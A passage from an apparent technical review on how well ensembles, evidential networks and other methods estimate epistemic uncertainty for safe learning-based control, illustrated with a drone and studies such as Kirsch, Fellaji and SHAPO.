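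Methods other than ensembles also have this problem. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods on 13 tabular datasets with real inputs and simulated outcomes, which let them calculate the correct uncertainty. For squared error, they define epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the functions that the data still allow plus the squared gap between the model's prediction and the average of those functions. Most methods tracked the variance better than the sum, so they missed the model's bias. Two methods related to Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values.

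### Randomness from training

Even without bias, disagreement among an ensemble's members may not measure all of the learner's uncertainty. Predictions depend on both the training set and the random starting weights. If all the members train on the same data, their disagreement reflects only the effect of the starting weights.

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) measured both effects on four classification tasks, three with images and one with news articles. They randomly reweighted each training set several times and trained a separate ensemble on each version. Changing the data contributed between 0.21 and 0.55 times as much uncertainty as changing the random seed. An ordinary ensemble's disagreement correlated strongly with the part due to the seed, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

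Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work well because they capture the larger part. Jiménez and colleagues regard leaving out the rest as a defect. They trained 200 networks on 20 simulated datasets and found that a ten-member ensemble underestimated the variation among them. Ensembles whose members train on different resamples of the data, as many in control do, also underestimated it. The theory of Jain and Bates assumes that some setting of the model matches the true process, so their result does not rule out shared bias.

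Their finding also matters for exploration. If much of the disagreement comes from training, an exploration bonus partly rewards randomness in training. Training a larger ensemble and averaging its predictions may then improve the model with less effort than another flight.

### Larger networks disagree less

A model with more adjustable parts can fit the same data in more ways, so its epistemic uncertainty should be higher. In a simple linear model with p independent coefficients and n measurements, the average epistemic variance is

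p / (1/s² + n/λ),

where s² is the prior variance of each coefficient and λ is the noise variance. With s² = λ = 1 and 99 measurements, it is 0.1 for 10 coefficients and 0.2 for 20.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, found the opposite in neural networks. They trained image classifiers on three standard datasets, with two hidden layers ranging from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. In theory, each step to a smaller network should lower the mutual information. For ordinary ensembles, this happened in 0% of steps on handwritten digits (MNIST), 17% on house numbers (SVHN) and 15% on small photographs (CIFAR-10). Adding training data reduced the uncertainty in only 42% of steps on the photographs.

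*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests a possible explanation. A wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones, and such averages differ from each other much less than their members do. In the unfamiliar part of the drone's room, the networks' predictions had a variance of 0.36, and the share due to noise was 0.1. If each prediction were the average of 100 such networks, the variance would fall to 0.0036 and the share due to noise would rise to 0.92. That is above UPSi's threshold of 0.9, so UPSi would allow the action even though the drone has never flown there.

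Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups and measuring the disagreement between group averages. The disagreement collapsed as the groups grew, even on unfamiliar images, and the ability to recognise those images as unfamiliar slowly declined. The disagreement also collapsed in a one-dimensional regression with four data points. Kirsch then extracted ten different subnetworks from a single wide network, and they disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks. This last result fits the explanation but does not prove it.

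Lower disagreement is not necessarily a problem if errors shrink even faster. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) split a model's avoidable prediction error into the part that an ensemble removes by averaging, which reflects disagreement among its members, and the part that remains, which includes errors all members share. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the first part by about 31% and the second by about 42%. Disagreement therefore accounted for a growing share of the error, although the exact share depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

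The harm from a collapse in estimated uncertainty depends on how a controller uses the estimate. On handwritten digits, widening Kirsch's networks lowered their uncertainty estimates everywhere but made them slightly better at ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones. Such a drop makes a fixed threshold too permissive. Infoprop and UNISafe set their thresholds from the model's uncertainty on recorded data, so they can adjust to a uniform drop but not to a bias that all the networks share.

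### Evidential networks and arbitrary uncertainty

SEVI's evidential critic outputs a best estimate m and three numbers, ν, α and β, that describe its uncertainty. How well these fit the training data depends only on m, α and the combination β(1 + ν)/(να). Different values of ν can therefore fit the data equally well.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| α | 2 | 2 |
| ν | 10 | 0.5 |
| β | 1 | 0.37 |
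| β(1 + ν)/(να) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Epistemic variance, β/(ν(α − 1)) | 0.10 | 0.73 |

A and B have the same m, so no measurement can distinguish them. But SEVI's threshold of 0.45 would permit the action under A and override it under B. The penalty in SEVI's training selects between them, so the size of the uncertainty depends partly on how strongly the designer applies that penalty.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that this ambiguity exists for several common types of evidential network. They also prove that, with another training method, an evidential network can achieve the best possible score while estimating its epistemic uncertainty as zero, however little data it has. Adding a penalty prevents this but in effect fixes the total uncertainty that the network distributes over its training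 data.

They also compared the evidential networks' uncertainty estimates with the variation among ordinary networks trained on 100 fresh datasets. The two differed substantially at every penalty strength they tried, even in regions with plenty of data. The estimates may still rank inputs usefully. This would explain how SEVI could reduce unsafe events with a threshold chosen from labelled runs, even if the threshold value of 0.45 has no meaning of its own.

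### From classifiers to controllers

None of these studies involved controlling a machine. Fellaji and colleagues tested classifiers, as did Jain and Bates. Kirsch tested mainly classifiers, and Jürgens and colleagues used simulated classification and regression problems. Regression is closer to predicting a machine's next state, but neither Jiménez and colleagues nor Wizgall and colleagues let their models choose actions and collect the resulting data.

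The argument about shared bias is simple algebra, so it applies to any ensemble. The effect of network size is less certain to carry over to dynamics models, which are usually much smaller than modern image or language models, and Fellaji and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for regression. Eisele and colleagues' check of Dyna-SAuR's certain set is the best direct evidence from control, and it is encouraging but narrow.

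Unlike a classifier, a controller soon observes whether its prediction was right. But it also selects its own data, so an early mistake can keep it from taking the measurements that would correct the model.

### Noise mistaken for ignorance

The opposite error is to treat randomness as something more data could resolve. An agent rewarded for seeing things it cannot predict may stay in front of a television showing random static, because the static never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. The drone could get stuck at the fan in the same way.

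An exploration bonus can favour the fan even when it uses a correct measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the drone has flown above the fan 20 times and visited the quiet corner once. If the noise variance is 0.99 above the fan and 0.01 in the corner, the remaining variance due to ignorance is about 0.05 above the fan and 0.01 in the corner. A bonus proportional to the standard deviation is therefore more than twice as large above the fan (0.22 against 0.10). But the next flight there provides only 0.025 nats of information about the dynamics, compared with 0.35 nats in the corner. Unlike the standard deviation of the model's mean, mutual information accounts for the noise in the next measurement.

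A safety filter that makes the same mistake treats noisy but harmless states as unsafe. The air above the fan, for example, may be safe if the nearest wall is three metres away. In UNISafe's block-stacking test, a filter of this kind often left the task unfinished. Vlastelica and colleagues add that an agent with too little data may overestimate its uncertainty and avoid parts of the state space.

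Several studies question whether a network can separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to ignorance. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) advises caution about using ensembles to tell them apart. In its experiments, the networks in an ensemble did not show the extra disagreement expected on unfamiliar data after allowing for each network's own uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes a test on a large collection of photographs in which an ensemble's estimates of noise and ignorance were almost perfectly correlated. It also reports that estimates of noise detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimates of ignorance did.

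*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its classifier had higher epistemic uncertainty when it made mistakes, while its noise estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. The noise estimate matched disagreement between human labellers, but only on datasets that recorded it. An engineer could get similar evidence by repeating the same action from the same state, since any variation in the results must come from noise or from something the model does not observe.

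Part of the problem in control comes from how a planner simulates trajectories. Suppose every network has correctly learned that a position error grows by a factor of 1.3 per step. If noise has spread the simulated positions by 0.2 m, the next predictions will differ by 0.26 m, even though the networks agree completely about the dynamics. Vlastelica and colleagues avoid this by also simulating an average path and asking every network for a prediction from the same point on it. In this example, those predictions would be identical. However, the average path can miss disagreement in places the drone would reach only if a gust pushed it there. Two of their four test tasks also used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of trained networks, so those tasks did not test how well the method works with learned models.

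### Hazards the constraint leaves out

A model can also be certain and correct while the machine does something dangerous. Suppose the drone's only constraint is to stay at least 20 cm from the walls. The networks predict its position perfectly, and it keeps that distance on every flight, but the downdraught from its rotors knocks a lamp off a shelf. The experiment would record no violations, because nobody included the lamp in the constraint.

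Better uncertainty estimates cannot prevent this accident, because the predictive entropy of the drone's position is already correctly low and the model makes no prediction about the lamp. More data could even make the accident more likely, since a learner with an accurate model has more freedom to fly close to the shelf. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats such harm as a separate problem, which it calls "avoiding negative side effects", and gives the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.

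The experiments described earlier have similar gaps. SBSRL penalised its race car only for energy lost in collisions, so the car could have overheated its motor without penalty. SEVI and UNISafe learn what counts as unsafe from labelled recordings, and the labels don't cover any kind of accident that nobody recorded or recognised.

A controller can also be uncertain about what people want. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such uncertainty can give an agent a reason to accept human intervention. This helps only if the preferences the agent considers possible include the one it is missing. Otherwise, someone has to look for hazards before the experiment and watch for unexpected ones while it runs.

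### Making networks disagree

Fellaji and colleagues propose a fix called a conflictual ensemble. For a problem with ten classes, it has ten networks, each with a slight preference for a different class. Training creates this preference by adding one imaginary example of the preferred class for every 20 real examples. Plentiful, clear training data override the preferences, but where the data are scarce or ambiguous, the networks should disagree.

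| | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to a smaller network that lowered uncertainty, ordinary | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| Steps to a smaller network that lowered uncertainty, conflictual | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Accuracy, ordinary | 93.5% | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Accuracy, conflictual | 93.9% | 69.3% | 61.8% |
| Detecting unfamiliar images, ordinary | 88.3% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
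| Detecting unfamiliar images, conflictual | 86.2% | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Detecting its own mistakes, ordinary | 93.4% | 82.6% | 74.8% |
| Detecting its own mistakes, conflictual | 93.2% | 78.2% | 74.1% |

The repair restored the expected effect of network size without reducing accuracy. But in the last two rows, which matter most for safety, the conflictual ensemble did slightly worse on all three datasets, so more disagreement did not make it better at detecting its own errors.

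The preferences also never disappear completely, because the number of imaginary examples grows with the data. Even with unlimited data and no doubt about the right class, the ten networks would still have about 0.1 nats of mutual information, and a designer would have to set any threshold above that level. It is also unclear how to apply the idea to dynamics, where the networks predict continuous quantities rather than classes.

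Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead penalized language models for agreeing with one another. The models disagreed more, but mainly because the individual models became worse, so the ensemble gained little.

### A policy that withstands small changes

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, look for uncertainty in the policy instead of the dynamics model. If a tiny change to the policy's weights makes its expected performance much worse, they take this as a sign that the learner has too little data to trust the policy. This sensitivity is called sharpness. Each update has three steps:

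1. The algorithm finds a slightly altered policy that performs as badly as possible while still choosing similar actions.
2. It calculates which change to the weights would improve this worse policy.
3. It applies that change to the original policy.

The main effect is on rare actions. Mani and colleagues analyse a simple Gaussian policy whose update size has an exact formula. With their example setting, an action three standard deviations from the policy's usual choice gets an update about 30% larger than normal if it turns out badly, and about 24% smaller if it turns out well. At one standard deviation, the updates change by only about 1%. The policy therefore moves away from rare failures faster than towards rare successes.

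A theorem links the permitted alteration δ to a level of pessimism. If uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian, planning for the α-quantile of performance corresponds to δ = z²/(2n), where n is the number of independent samples and z is the α-quantile of the standard Gaussian. With δ fixed at 0.005, the algorithm plans for the worst 5% of cases after about 270 samples and for the worst 0.08% after 1,000. Successive samples in reinforcement learning are strongly correlated, so nobody knows the effective n. Mani and colleagues therefore treat δ as a setting to tune.

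The researchers added SHAPO to several existing algorithms and tested them on two simulated navigation tasks and two simulated walking robots, with five repetitions each. SHAPO improved reward, safety or both across the tasks, and made episodes with very high costs less common. The researchers tuned SHAPO's two extra settings but left the original algorithms' settings unchanged, and this difference in tuning may account for part of the improvement.

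SHAPO does not forbid any action and has to experience some failures to learn from them. The experiments measured reward and cost but did not test whether sharpness was high where the policy was wrong. A policy can be insensitive to small changes and still be dangerous, for the same reason that five similar networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

Observed errors can reveal a bias that models share and that disagreement between them does not show. Jiménez and colleagues recommend testing for bias on data kept out of training and treating an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower limit on the true value. Cao and Bansal's adaptive filter applies a similar idea while the robot is running.

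The check should cover the direction of the errors as well as their size. Once the drone's networks have absorbed their bias into the noise estimate, they predict errors with a standard deviation of 0.54 m, so a typical error of 0.5 m looks normal. But noise makes the drone overshoot on some flights and fall short on others, while the bias always acts in the same direction. Over ten repeated flights, the average error due to noise would be only about 0.06 m, so an average of 0.5 m would clearly indicate a bias.

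Another option is to train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. Jiménez and colleagues note that this method is robust to bias but requires maintaining an additional model. But the second model has no errors to learn from in places the machine has never visited, so it must extrapolate there, like the first.

If the drone approaches the wall in small steps, a bias will show up in the errors while there is still room to stop, as long as the bias grows gradually rather than setting in suddenly.
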